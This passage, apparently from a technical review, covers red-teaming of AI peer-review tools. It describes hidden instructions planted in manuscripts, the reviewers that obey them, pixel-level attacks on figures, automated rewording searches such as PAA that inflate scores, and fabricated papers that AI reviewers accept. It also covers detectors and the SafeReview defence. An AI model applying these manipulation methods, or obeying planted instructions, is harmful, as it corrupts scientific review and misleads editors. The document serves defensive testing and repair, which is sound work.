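On 523 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2023, the attacks succeeded in 71% to 92% of cases, depending on the attack and the model. Success was defined much more loosely here than for the rewritten abstracts, where the rate was 38%. The model gave each paper eight scores, for qualities such as originality and clarity, and an attack counted as a success if their total rose by one point. The total rose by 2.4 to 4.7 points on average, or roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points per score.

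Chance could also produce many of these successes. The searches averaged between 25 and 69 model queries each and kept the version with the highest total. If an edit had no effect, but random variation raised the total by a point in one review out of ten, the best of 25 independent attempts would still count as a success 93% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁵). A significance test doesn't help if it uses the score used to pick the winning version. Testers need to have that version reviewed again and use only the new scores.

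The number of criticisms also fell, by up to about two per review on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers asked people to identify the attacked papers and the altered paragraphs, and concluded that people don't notice the edits. The results are better read as a reason to test small edits on current models than as an estimate of how often such edits work.

### Changes to figures

Some AI review tools look at a paper's figures as well as its text, so authors can use the figures to attack these tools too. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (Zhao, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduced PaperGuard, a benchmark of attacks on text and images. It contains 1,136 papers from ICLR and the publishing platform F1000Research, whose papers in the benchmark cover biomedicine and physics. The researchers mostly chose papers that referees had rejected or were inclined to reject.

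A digital figure is a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. Someone with full access to a model can calculate how a tiny change in each number would affect the model's output. The attack program adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that favours a higher score, recalculates and repeats. In symbols, for a figure i and a change δ, it looks for

the δ that maximises score(i + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

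where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is a limit small enough that people shouldn't see it. The altered figure shows the same curves and labels as before, and it contains no message to the model.

Zhao and colleagues tried three versions of this method on three small open models, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, Janus-Pro-7B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B. The attacks raised the total of eight scores, each from 1 to 10, by between 9.17 and 14.11 points. The strongest attack added an average of about 1.8 points per score.

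An ordinary author couldn't carry out this attack directly on a commercial model, whose internal values are secret. Zhao and colleagues present it as a stress test that gives an upper bound on vulnerability. An author could still alter a figure using an open model and hope that the change transfers to the real tool. File processing might also disrupt the attack. AAAI's system, for example, resampled every image to a fixed resolution, which could blur such fine changes. An operator can find out whether the attack still works only by running altered figures through its complete system. It should also test figures with random noise of the same strength, to check that any effect comes from the calculated pattern and not just from the loss of image quality.

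PaperGuard also includes attacks on the text. One searches for a string of characters that raises the score, but the string looks like gibberish, so a human referee who saw it would probably object. Another inserts ordinary instructions like those in the July 2025 preprints, in twelve variants. These instructions succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 80% of cases and raised the total score it gave by 14.14 points. This is surprising because Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, from the same generation, mostly resisted simple hidden instructions in other studies. PaperGuard's instructions were more varied, and some claimed authority or disguised the request as a routine task. A red team therefore can't conclude that a model is safe just because it ignored one blunt request.

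These instructions had their lowest success rate, 46%, against a small DeepSeek model. However, the model produced a review in the required format in only about 62% of cases, and it had not detected the attack. Testers should report unusable reviews separately, because otherwise a tool that often fails to produce a usable review will look secure.

### Does clearer writing deserve a better score?

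The main objection to the rewriting studies is that rewriting may have improved some of the papers. Referees are supposed to care about clarity, and ICLR's review form has a separate score for presentation. An author who explains the contribution more clearly has done nothing wrong, and a tool that gives the clearer version a higher score is working as intended.

Baumann and colleagues reply that laundering adds no experiments, targets the AI reviewer's preferences and happens without human oversight, so authors risk publishing errors or plagiarised text. These are good reasons to disapprove of the practice, but they don't show that any particular paper's higher score is undeserved, because an automatic rewrite can make a paper clearer. To show that, an experiment has to rule out better communication as the cause of the higher score. The studies used several controls that help with this.

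| Control | Explanation it helps to rule out | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Change only the abstract | The new version added analysis to the rest of the paper | Li and colleagues |
| Check that the meaning is the same | The new text claims more than the old | Kaneko; Li and colleagues, for restated abstracts only |
| Reword without using the reviewer's scores | Any rewording raises the score | Kaneko; Wang and colleagues, with neutral claims |
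| Compare soundness scores with presentation scores | The reviewer rewarded only better prose | Li and colleagues |
| Make changes that can't help a reader | The paper became clearer | Lin and colleagues, with typing errors; Zhao and colleagues, with altered pixels |

A new abstract might reasonably improve a paper's presentation score, but it can't make the experiments more sound, so comparing the soundness and presentation scores is informative. Li and colleagues found that scores for soundness and contribution rose more than those for presentation. However, their averages cover only successful attacks, selected because the overall rating rose. If the overall rating generally follows soundness and contribution more closely than presentation, that selection alone could produce the pattern. Reporting the three scores for every paper would avoid the problem.

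They also measured fluency by how well an older language model, GPT-2 XL, could predict the words of each abstract. New abstracts appeared slightly less fluent than the originals, and the other two strategies made no obvious difference. If the scores were calculated correctly, this seems to rule out smoother prose as the cause. However, the formula printed in their appendix gives more predictable text a lower fluency score, which is backwards. If they used that formula, the new abstracts were slightly more fluent. Either way, a predictable abstract can still explain the work badly.

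The clearest tests use changes that can't help a reader, such as typing errors or invisible changes to a figure. If the score rises after such a change, the cause must be a fault in the tool or chance. The typing-error results may be largely due to chance because the success criterion was so loose. The figure results are stronger, but they come from small models to which the attackers had full access. Neither set of results shows how much of the gain from a rewritten abstract is undeserved.

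Kaneko's control comes closer to answering that question. On the ICLR scale, rewordings made without feedback from the reviewer raised the average score by 0.4 points, while rewordings selected for their scores raised it by 1.0 to 2.2. General polishing could therefore account for roughly a fifth to two fifths of the gain. The rest could still include some real improvement, since a search for high scores may also find clearer sentences.

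Expert judgement would settle more. The threat model of Li and colleagues allows only rewordings that leave the experts' score almost unchanged, but they did not ask experts to score the papers. A red team could give scientists from the field both versions in random order, without saying which is the original, and then calculate

undeserved shift = rise in the tool's score − rise in the experts' score

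If the tool's score and the experts' scores both rise by half a point, the tool has responded to an improvement that the experts also see. If only the tool's score rises, the tool has responded to something that experts don't value. Individual experts are inconsistent, so testers would need many comparisons to detect a difference of half a point. It would be easier to ask the experts narrower questions, such as whether the new abstract makes any claim that the paper doesn't support.

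Testers can also plant a known error in the body of the paper and reword only the abstract. A clearer abstract gives a reviewer no reason to overlook an error in the body. If the tool reports the error less often after the rewording, and the drop is larger than the noise floor, the rewording has harmed the review. Choi and colleagues used planted flaws to test hidden instructions, and the same design would work for rewording.

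Experiments like these can show that a tool is at fault, but not that an author is. One author may have tried 20 abstracts on a private AI reviewer and kept the highest-scoring one, while another may have arrived at the same sentences by asking a chatbot to improve the English. Unless the new text misrepresents the research, an editor has no fair basis for treating the two papers differently.

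## Automated search for exploits

An automated search for exploits usually uses two AI models. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red-teaming for language models, describes how one model writes an attack and submits it to the target, the other evaluates the result, and the first then revises the attack. When the target is a review tool, the score it gives can replace the second model's evaluation.

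### The search loop

1. Have the tool review the clean manuscript several times.
2. Have the attacking model propose one or more changes, and discard any that break the rules, for example by altering the science.
3. Have the tool review the changed versions.
4. Record how far each version moved the chosen outcome, such as the score or the mention of a planted error.
5. Keep the best version so far and show the attacking model which attempts worked.
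6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out.
7. Collect fresh reviews of the winning version and the clean copy, then test the attack on papers that the search never used.

An author who runs this loop wants one good result for one paper, so they can stop at the first success, skip step 7 and discard the failures. However, they will usually have to search on a stand-in reviewer. An operator can search on the real tool and wants a list of weaknesses to repair, so the operator's program should divide its attempts among many classes of attack, continue after a success, and log every attempt. Without a record of the failures, nobody can calculate a success rate or tell whether a later repair has lowered it.

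How testers carry out step 7 depends on the attack. They can move a hidden instruction unchanged into a new paper, but a reworded abstract fits only one paper. To test rewording, they have to repeat the whole search on new papers with the same budget and report how often the search succeeds.

The attacking model can be an ordinary chatbot, as in the studies here, or a model trained for the purpose, as in SafeReview (covered with the repairs). An honest author may also follow steps 2 to 6 when revising a draft with an AI reviewer's help. Hatzel and colleagues call this gaming when the only aim is a better automated review.

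### The Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack

Kaneko's Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack (PAA), from January 2026, runs the loop on a paper's abstract. A language model writes eight rewordings. The program puts each one into the paper's source file, produces a PDF and has an AI reviewer score it using a conference's instructions to referees. The attacking model then receives earlier rewordings with their scores and writes new ones meant to score higher. After 32 steps and 2,048 reviews, the program returns the highest-scoring version.

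Two automatic checks enforce the constraint on meaning. The program discards a rewording if its BERTScore, a measure of similarity to the original, falls below 0.85. It also discards a rewording if its perplexity is more than 1.2 times the original's. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and awkward or garbled writing tends to score high.

A similarity score can miss a small change that reverses a claim, so the human check matters. Kaneko's human checkers rated how well the abstracts preserved the original meaning on a scale from 0 to 2. PAA's abstracts averaged 1.7 to 1.8, about the same as plain rewordings. Abstracts from PAIR, a general attack search that isn't required to preserve the meaning, averaged 0.5 to 0.7.

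Kaneko tested PAA on 128 unaccepted papers for each of five conferences, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as reviewers. On AAAI's scale of 1 to 8, the average score rose from 3.0 to between 4.4 and 5.7, depending on the attacking model, while plain rewordings reached 3.5. On NeurIPS's scale of 1 to 6, it rose from 2.3 to between 2.9 and 4.8, while plain rewordings reached 2.5. The gains were generally smallest when the attacking model was OLMo 3 or Qwen 3, two open models that were not among the reviewers.

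Reviews with larger score gains were not noticeably more positive in tone, so a red team that looked only for suspiciously enthusiastic reviews would miss many of these attacks.

It is unclear how much of the gain is luck. The published scores average three runs of the reviewers, but Kaneko does not say whether those runs came after the search had picked the winning rewording. The algorithm as printed also reviews each of the first eight rewordings once and each later rewording eight times, so one unusually high score at the start could decide the result.

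### Why the best of ten versions looks better than it is

Suppose that a tool's scores for the same paper vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A program tries ten rewrites, none of which has any effect, and has the tool review each once. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the highest of ten scores lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so

expected apparent gain = 1.54 × 0.5 ≈ 0.77 points

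The program would report a gain of three quarters of a point from rewrites that had no real effect. Trying more versions increases this false gain, and averaging several reviews of each version reduces it.

| Useless versions tried | Apparent gain, one review each | Apparent gain, eight reviews each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| 256 | 1.41 | 0.50 |

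The last row matches the 32 × 8 rewordings in PAA's main search. If Kaneko's reviewers were this noisy, and the published scores were also used to pick the winners, luck could add about half a point. PAA's gains on the ICLR scale were 1.0 to 2.2 points, so luck could explain perhaps half of the smallest gain, but less than half of the larger ones.

As with the typing-error attacks, reviewing the winning version again removes this error. If the rewrites had no effect, the new scores will on average match the clean copy's, and the 0.77 gain will disappear.

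In practice some rewrites will help a little and others will hurt. Suppose their true effects average zero with standard deviation τ, and the noise in a version's score has standard deviation σ. Then

share of the winner's apparent gain that is real = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, one fifth of the apparent gain is real, so the best of ten versions looks 0.86 points better but is really about 0.17 points better. If the program averages eight reviews of each version, two thirds of the apparent gain is real, and the winner is about 0.31 points better. Repeated reviews during the search help the program find a stronger attack, but they require eight times as many reviews. A compromise that needs fewer is to review every version once and then repeat the reviews only for the few that look best.

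Reviews from a different model can also provide a check. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an AI system revise rejected papers with help from an AI reviewer. Because that reviewer both guided and graded the revisions, they also used a second one, Stanford Reviewer, which gave later revisions higher scores too.

In PAA's transfer tests, attacked papers still scored 0.5 to 1.1 points above the originals when the final reviewer was not the model used in the search. The search picks the highest-scoring version partly by luck, but that luck can't inflate a different model's score. This rise is therefore better evidence of a real effect than the larger rise seen when the same model did both jobs. Part of the gap between the two rises must still come from wording that suits the search model in particular. For an operator, new reviews from its own tool remain the most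 direct test.

### Fixed and optimised hidden instructions

In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a search could improve on the hidden instructions that authors already use. They took four instructions from real manuscripts and put each into 100 randomly chosen ICLR 2025 submissions. In the iterative version of the attack, a model was given the last instruction and the resulting review, then wrote a stronger instruction. It repeated this for up to three rounds, stopping early if the paper scored 10 out of 10.

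| Hidden instruction | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.03 | 7.06 | 5.73 |
| Least effective of the four fixed ones | 6.92 | 7.73 | 5.78 |
| Most effective of the four fixed ones | 8.94 | 9.86 | 6.97 |
| Optimised from a request for praise | 9.75 | 9.94 | 6.76 |
| Optimised from a request for praise and acceptance | 9.84 | 10.00 | 6.99 |

The search clearly helped against Gemini. The plain request for praise had no effect, but one round of revision raised the average score to 9.18, too large a jump to be luck. A red team that tried only the original wording would have judged the model safe from that class of attack. DeepSeek's scores had little room to rise because the best fixed instruction already brought them close to 10.

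The result for GPT-5 is less convincing. Zhou and colleagues averaged three reviews to score the fixed instructions, but for the optimised ones they recorded the highest score from any round. When they repeated the fixed tests on GPT-5, the average over 100 papers typically shifted by about 0.04 points, which implies that a single paper's score varies by about 0.04 × √100 = 0.4 points. Even if optimisation had no effect, taking the best of three rounds would then raise the score by about 0.3 points. Without this advantage, three rounds of optimisation probably did slightly worse than the best fixed instruction.

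The transfer test is fairer because a second model gave each paper a new review. Instructions optimised on GPT-5 raised Gemini's average score to 9.12 and DeepSeek's to 9.78. GPT-5's average was 6.77 with instructions optimised on Gemini and 5.88 with those optimised on DeepSeek. The best fixed instructions had scored nearly as high or higher on all three models.

However, an author could not know in advance which fixed instruction to copy. The one that worked best on Gemini and DeepSeek barely affected GPT-5. Optimising on a resistant stand-in such as GPT-5 avoided this guesswork and worked well on both other models.

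In the same test, papers with instructions that GPT-5 had helped to optimise averaged 7.96 when GPT-5 reviewed them, one point above the best fixed instruction. Each instruction was the best of nine candidates. Zhou and colleagues do not make clear whether the 7.96 comes from new reviews or from the reviews used to choose the instructions. If it comes from new reviews, a longer search does help against GPT-5. Otherwise, luck explains part of the gain.

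### Searching over many kinds of change

PAA and the iterative attack each explore one class of attack. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an operator's loop with a program called SCOPE-Fuzzer. Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many generated inputs to find those it handles wrongly. SCOPE-Fuzzer chooses among six ways of changing an abstract, such as using denser vocabulary, making bolder claims or putting more emphasis on social benefit. It builds on an approach that succeeds and switches to another after a failure.

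Before running the search, Chen and colleagues tried one fixed version of each change on 300 papers and seven review systems. Scores fell more often than they rose in most combinations of change and system. They then tried up to ten versions of each change on 93 papers and three systems. The fixed version had missed between 53% and 76% of the papers for which at least one version raised the score, so the first test probably overstated the tools' resistance to this kind of manipulation.

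That comparison also favours the larger number of attempts. Chen and colleagues switched off random sampling, so the same file always got the same score, and they argue that this rules out regression to the mean. But a trivial change in wording can still move a model's score, and each new version is another chance for that to happen. Their other main finding, that papers with low first scores tended to rise and papers with high ones to fall, is what regression to the mean would produce. They could have separated the two explanations by putting ten neutral rewordings through the same procedure.

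If a review tool doesn't use random sampling, a wording that raises a paper's score by luck is still a fault the operator can reproduce, because the author who submits that exact file will get the higher score. But the effect may vanish when the operator changes a word of the prompt, so it is weak evidence of the tool's general weaknesses.

When allowed more than one review per paper, SCOPE-Fuzzer found more score increases than PAA and two simpler searches. Choosing among the six changes at random worked almost as well as choosing by feedback, which suggests that the variety of changes mattered more than how they were selected. The three systems attacked were research tools, one of them built on the open model Qwen3-32B, so the results may not hold for leading commercial models.

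In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026), the attacking system could rewrite a paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and related work, and rephrase its methods, but could not change data, figures, equations or proofs. In each round it read the reviews, planned a response to the main criticisms, edited the paper and obtained new reviews. It kept a revision only if the reviews praised the paper more without criticising it much more harshly. Otherwise, it went back to the best earlier version.

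Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 across Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini after at most eight rounds. About 75% of papers gained at least one point. When a paper's main weakness was missing experiments, its score tended to level off at 5.0 to 5.5, so the evidence still affected the scores to some extent.

The reviewers saw more strengths in 86% of rounds, but they judged the weaknesses more severely in 32%. The criticism became more severe in 16% of the rounds that raised the overall score. An operator would have to track both the score and the criticism to notice this.

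Yang and colleagues also ran PAA on a subset of their papers, where it raised scores by only 0.46 points on Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.27 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Baumann and colleagues' paper laundering, a single rewrite without any search, raised them by 0.33 and 0.25. Kaneko reported far larger gains for PAA, but on papers that all had low first scores, which leave more room for gains and for regression to the mean. Yang and colleagues chose papers with middling scores, and they were testing PAA as a competitor to their own method, with their own settings. An operator should therefore measure a search method on its own tool before relying on a published gain.

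### Fabricated papers and the BadScientist result

An AI tester can also write entire papers. For *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers on 25 AI topics with invented results and no experiments, to test whether AI reviewers detect research that never took place. This is not a search loop, because the writing system received no reviews from which to learn what the reviewers favoured.

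The system used five forms of deception, separately and together, and wrote four papers on each topic for each approach. OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 scored every paper, and the average of their scores decided the outcome. To set realistic thresholds, Jiang and colleagues had the same models score 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. A threshold of 7 produced the acceptance rate closest to the conference's own, which was about 32%. At the looser threshold of 6.67, a real paper had an estimated chance of at least 50% of being accepted by human referees.

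| Deception | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.67 | At least one model raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Selective comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Decorative statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

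The headline rate of 82% is for one form of deception at the looser threshold. Arguably the more serious finding is that, at the stricter threshold, the fabricated papers did about as well as real submissions or better, whichever form of deception the system used.

The reviewers often raised doubts about a paper's integrity and still scored it high enough for acceptance. The model o3 raised most of the concerns, and it gave such scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it doubted, depending on the deception. The figure for o4-mini reached 100% in three of the six conditions, but each of those percentages is based on a handful of papers because o4-mini rarely raised concerns.

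Jiang and colleagues conclude that the concerns models raise have little influence on their scores. The process did not require a concern to lower the score, so a model could list a suspicious result among the weaknesses and still reward the paper for its large improvements and tidy presentation. Some concerns may also have been mild, since GPT-5 decided which comments counted as concerns, and a referee who likes a paper can still reasonably ask for verification.

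Explicitly asking for a fabrication check did not solve the problem. In a test with 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share of papers flagged with at least one integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. The published rates combine real and fabricated papers, so some of the extra acceptances may have been deserved. Only o3 clearly beat chance at telling the two apart, and it flagged 45% of the real papers as well as 82% of the fabricated ones.

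These reviewers could not run code or search the literature, and no human read their reviews before the decision. A system like AAAI's might catch more fabrications. An operator can check how well its own tool does by submitting fabricated papers to a test copy.

### Human and automated testers

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes manual testing as slow, expensive and liable to miss some attacks, and finds that automation saves time and money. Automated attacks on review tools can still be expensive. At AAAI's cost of up to $1 per review, PAA's 2,048 reviews per paper could cost about $2,000, or $200,000 for 100 papers. The abstract-rewriting study that tried 20 candidates spent about $1 per paper. Searching on a cheaper stand-in would reduce the cost but miss attacks that work only on the full system.

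The largest direct comparison of automated and manual attacks comes from general language-model security. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges on Crucible, a practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and they may already have been more skilled, so the difference does not show how much automation would help an average tester.

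*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two further reasons for caution: competitions attract many beginners, who lower the average human success rate, and a program can make far more attempts than a person in the same time. A success rate per attempt therefore makes human testers look weak if most are novices, and a program look weak if it succeeds by trying many quick variations. Cost per confirmed weakness would be a fairer measure.

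Programs cover known attacks more thoroughly than people do, because they can try each class of attack on hundreds of papers without skipping a combination. But a program searches only where its designers let it. PAA edits only the abstract, so it could not have discovered an attack through a figure or a rebuttal. People can notice a route that nobody listed. In the competition that CAISI helped to analyse, a few individuals found most of the widely effective families of attacks.

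Operators need a way to check whether a program has found anything new. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores a finding's novelty by its distance from known attacks. It also measures how many threat categories the search covers and how often a failure recurs, and has experts check a sample of reported failures to estimate how many are false alarms. When testing a review tool, operators should count a thousand abstracts that all exaggerate the same kind of claim as one weakness.

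False alarms are a particular problem for automated searches on review tools. The highest-scoring version of a paper may have received a lucky review, its scientific content may have changed, or it may really be clearer. Repeating the review can expose luck, but scientists from the field have to judge whether the science changed or the writing improved. A lucky review can also fool human testers, but they make fewer attempts and can read each altered paper. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* recommends that people devise the strategies and programs carry them out. For review tools, people should also check the results.

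None of these general studies tested a review tool, and no published experiment seems to compare human testers with an automated search on the same tool. An operator could run one by giving both sides the same papers, access and budget, with wages included. Scientists who did not know which side had produced each attack would then examine the winning versions, and the operator would count the distinct weaknesses that still appeared in fresh reviews.

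## Turning findings into repairs

A red team's findings make a peer-review tool more secure only once the operator repairs the weaknesses. A repair has worked if the attack succeeds less often and honest papers still get the same reviews as before.

### One finding, from report to repair

Suppose a red team reports that a tool accepted 34 of 100 papers it had previously rejected after a hidden instruction was added to them. The tool also accepted 8 of the 100 clean copies on a second review, so the net effect is 26 percentage points. The operator first reproduces this result from the red team's files, using the same model version, prompt and settings.

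It then looks for the step that failed. A log of the text the model received shows whether the instruction survived the file conversion. If it did, two steps failed, because the software passed on text that readers can't see and the model obeyed it. The operator could repair either step. Zhou and colleagues note that a tool that reads only pictures of the pages wouldn't receive the hidden text they used.

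The quickest fix is a filter that deletes sentences resembling the reported instruction. After the operator installs one and reruns the attack, the tool accepts 9 of the 100 attacked copies, about the same as for clean ones. But when the testers try new wording in a different part of the paper, it accepts 27, because the filter misses the new instruction and the model still reads it. The operator therefore replaces the filter with software that removes all text that doesn't appear on the page.

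Zhou and colleagues found that an adaptive attacker could partly defeat a simple detector. Testers therefore need to develop new attacks against the repaired tool as well as replay the old ones.

Repairs need to be tested separately on honest papers, because a tool that has become harsher on every paper will also accept fewer attacked ones and could be mistaken for a repaired one. The operator can compare scores, decisions and the number of planted errors found in clean copies before and after the change, allowing for the noise floor. The sample should include papers about prompt injection, which may quote instructions for legitimate reasons.

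Finally, the operator adds the case to a permanent test set, with both copies of the paper and the expected result. It reruns the set whenever the model, prompt or file conversion changes. With 50 cases, two copies of each and five reviews per copy, a rerun takes 500 reviews, or up to $500 at AAAI's cost per paper. Developers shouldn't see all the cases, since they could end up tuning the tool to pass only those.

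Changing the model can alter the results considerably. When Ma and colleagues tested instructions that venues might hide in papers to make chatbots refuse to review them, the average success rate on ChatGPT fell from 39% with GPT-5.1 to 19% with GPT-5.2. A model change could also reopen a weakness that the operator had fixed.

### Comparing the file with the rendered page

Software can look for hidden text by comparing a file's text with what people see on the page. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a program that searches each block of text for passages resembling instructions to an AI. When it finds one, it makes an image of that part of the page and runs character-recognition software on it. If the suspicious words are in the file but not in the image, the program reports them.

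This comparison doesn't depend on how the author hid the text. Murray tried a range of hiding methods in 26 test documents, and the program found the instruction every time. Unlike detectors that look only at the text, the comparison also doesn't mistake visible instructions, such as the many quoted in Murray's own paper, for hidden ones.

Murray reports a false-alarm rate of about 0.092%, or roughly one paper in 1,100, on the papers accepted at ICML 2025. The weak point is the initial search, which by default looks for passages similar in meaning to ten typical phrases. If an author asked for something unusual, the program might never examine that part of the page. Comparing all the text would close this gap, but it would take more computing and probably cause false alarms wherever the software misread a formula.

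In *ChatGPT*, Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) combined a similar comparison with a search for instruction-like text. The combined method correctly sorted ten clean ICLR papers and ten with hidden instructions. But ten clean papers are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of clean papers would have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten (0.75¹⁰).

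An operator can also prevent some attacks without accusing anyone by giving the model only the text that the software recovers from images of the rendered pages. But the software can misread equations and tables, a problem AAAI's developers had already encountered, and these errors could make reviews of honest papers worse. An instruction in the small print of a figure would still reach the model, and no file check can detect rewording.

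### Testing whether a review is stable

Gharami and colleagues propose a second check for files that look normal. Software makes several slightly different versions of the paper, for example by paraphrasing or shuffling some of the text, and the tool reviews each one. If y is the original review, yⱼ the review of version j, k the number of versions and d a measure of how much two reviews differ, then

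instability = (1/k) × Σ d(y, yⱼ)

A paper is suspect if small edits to it change its reviews by more than a chosen threshold. An attack may depend on its exact wording and stop working when that changes, whereas reviews of an honest paper should stay much the same.

They describe this test but report no separate result. Honest papers could easily fail it, since 55% of the unedited papers in the study by Hatzel and colleagues got a different score on a second review. A simple request for praise could pass, because it is still a request for praise after paraphrasing.

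Some attacks make reviews more consistent. *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI reviewer that gives each paper four ratings. On 140 attacked papers, the average standard deviation of the four ratings fell from 0.88 to 0.09, and the ratings usually all became 6. The researchers had selected papers on which their defence later worked, and they compared ratings of a single version, so the result doesn't directly test the proposal, but it suggests that operators should look for unusual agreement as well as unusual disagreement.

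Running the stability test on 23,000 papers, with ten extra versions of each to review, could cost up to $230,000 at AAAI's rate. An operator could save most of that by testing only the papers that a cheaper check has flagged.

### Detecting instructions before the review

Other detectors scan the manuscript before the review begins for anything addressed to an AI. The main difficulty is that the instruction may be one sentence in a long paper. Zhao and colleagues compared several approaches on equal numbers of clean papers, papers with known attacks, and papers with attacks they had kept out of the detectors' reference material. The table shows their results for attacks on text.

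| Detector | Attacked papers caught | Clean papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General moderation filter | 0% | 0% |
| Language model asked to judge the paper | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier applied to overlapping sections | 0% | 35% |
| Classifier applied to a numerical summary of the paper | 0% | 12% |
| PaperGuard's passage search | 92.9% | 0% |

Moderation filters are designed to detect harmful content, and a request for a good review isn't harmful in that sense. The language model caught every attack only because it flagged every paper. The published accuracy figures for the two classifiers don't match the rates in the table, so those rows may be unreliable.

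PaperGuard introduces a search method that divides a submission into short passages and figures. It converts each into a list of numbers representing its meaning or appearance, then finds the ones closest to a library of known attacks. Another language model checks whether these matches contain an actual instruction or merely discuss one, and the method flags the submission only if that model confirms an instruction. The checking model also reads text that the submission's author controls, so a red team should try to manipulate it too.

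The 92.9% combines known and unseen attacks. If all the misses were among the unseen attacks, the detector missed about one in seven of them. An operator needs the two rates separately, because the rate for unseen attacks is a better guide to how the detector will perform on new ones.

The passage search also found the instructions in all 17 real preprints from Lin's collection whose source files were available. A language model acting as judge found them in 11, this time without false alarms, so its behaviour evidently depends heavily on the setup. Zhao and colleagues take the passage search's result as evidence that their method generalises. But much of the wording in those preprints was nearly identical and of a kind their library covers, so the result is stronger evidence that the method catches known attacks than that it catches new ones.

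For altered figures, the passage search caught 90.3% of attacks, but its false-alarm rate is unclear. The researchers call it near zero and report it as 0.10 in a table of percentages. But the same column lists 1.00 for a judge that they say flagged 100% of clean papers, which would make 0.10 mean 10%. At a conference with 23,000 papers, a rate of 0.10% would produce about 23 false alarms, and a rate of 10% about 2,300.

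Xin and colleagues tested a ready-made detector, PromptGuard 2, on papers that all contained attacks, and rejected every paper it flagged. This rejected 88.1% of the papers that human referees had accepted, so they conclude that the detector blocks far too much. But a perfect detector would have rejected all of them, and the test doesn't show how often PromptGuard 2 would flag a paper with no attack.

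### Why a flag should not mean automatic rejection

Even a fairly accurate detector will mostly flag honest papers if attacks are rare. Suppose that 115 of a conference's 23,000 papers contain an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest papers. It will flag about 104 attacked papers and 229 honest ones, or 333 in total, so

share of flagged papers that are attacks = 104 / 333 ≈ 31%

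Automatic rejection would punish more than two honest papers for every attack it stopped. The false-alarm rate strongly affects this ratio, as the table shows for the same 115 attacks and 90% detection rate.

| False-alarm rate | Honest papers flagged | Share of flagged papers that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.092%, as Murray measured | 21 | 83% |
| 1% | 229 | 31% |
| 10% | 2,289 | 4% |

At Murray's rate, automatic rejection would still throw out 21 papers by honest authors, so a person should look at the flagged passage before anyone penalises the author. Checking 333 papers at ten minutes each would take about 56 hours, which a large conference could manage. The checker also needs the author's original upload, because the venue itself may have added the hidden text, as ICML's organisers did in 2026. Meanwhile, the tool can review a copy with the suspicious text removed, so a false flag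 doesn't hurt an honest author's review.

The detector would also miss 11 or 12 of the 115 attacks. If a committee treated unflagged papers as safe, it might examine those reviews less carefully than it would without the detector.

### SafeReview

Xin and colleagues instead retrain the model that writes the review. Their method, SafeReview, trains two models in turn. The attacker learns to write 8 to 12 sentences that raise a paper's rating when they are inserted into the paper. The defender, which is the reviewing model, learns to write the same review whether or not the paper contains them. The defender starts as DeepReviewer-14B, an open model that simulates four referees, whose ratings the researchers average.

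For each paper, the attacker writes eight different insertions. Its reward for each is the rating of the attacked copy minus the rating of the clean copy. The training method, called group relative policy optimisation, compares the eight rewards with one another:

advantage = (reward − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

If the mean gain is 0.5 points and the standard deviation is 0.25, an insertion that gains 1 point has an advantage of +2. Training makes the attacker more likely to write insertions like this one and less likely to write those with a negative advantage. A penalty keeps the attacker from changing too much in one round.

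The defender then trains on fresh insertions from the improved attacker. For each attacked paper p′, the researchers take the review the defender wrote of the clean copy, y⁺, and the one it wrote of the attacked copy, y⁻. They train it to prefer y⁺ even when it is reading p′, using direct preference optimisation, which minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|p′) / π₀(y⁺|p′)) − log(π(y⁻|p′) / π₀(y⁻|p′))])

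Here π is the probability that the defender assigns to a review after reading the attacked paper, and π₀ is the same probability before this round of training. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the clean review becomes more likely and the manipulated one less likely.

This training doesn't require anyone to write correct reviews, which keeps it inexpensive. But the defender learns to reproduce its own clean review, so it also learns to miss any errors that review missed. The researchers say that improving review quality is outside the method's scope.

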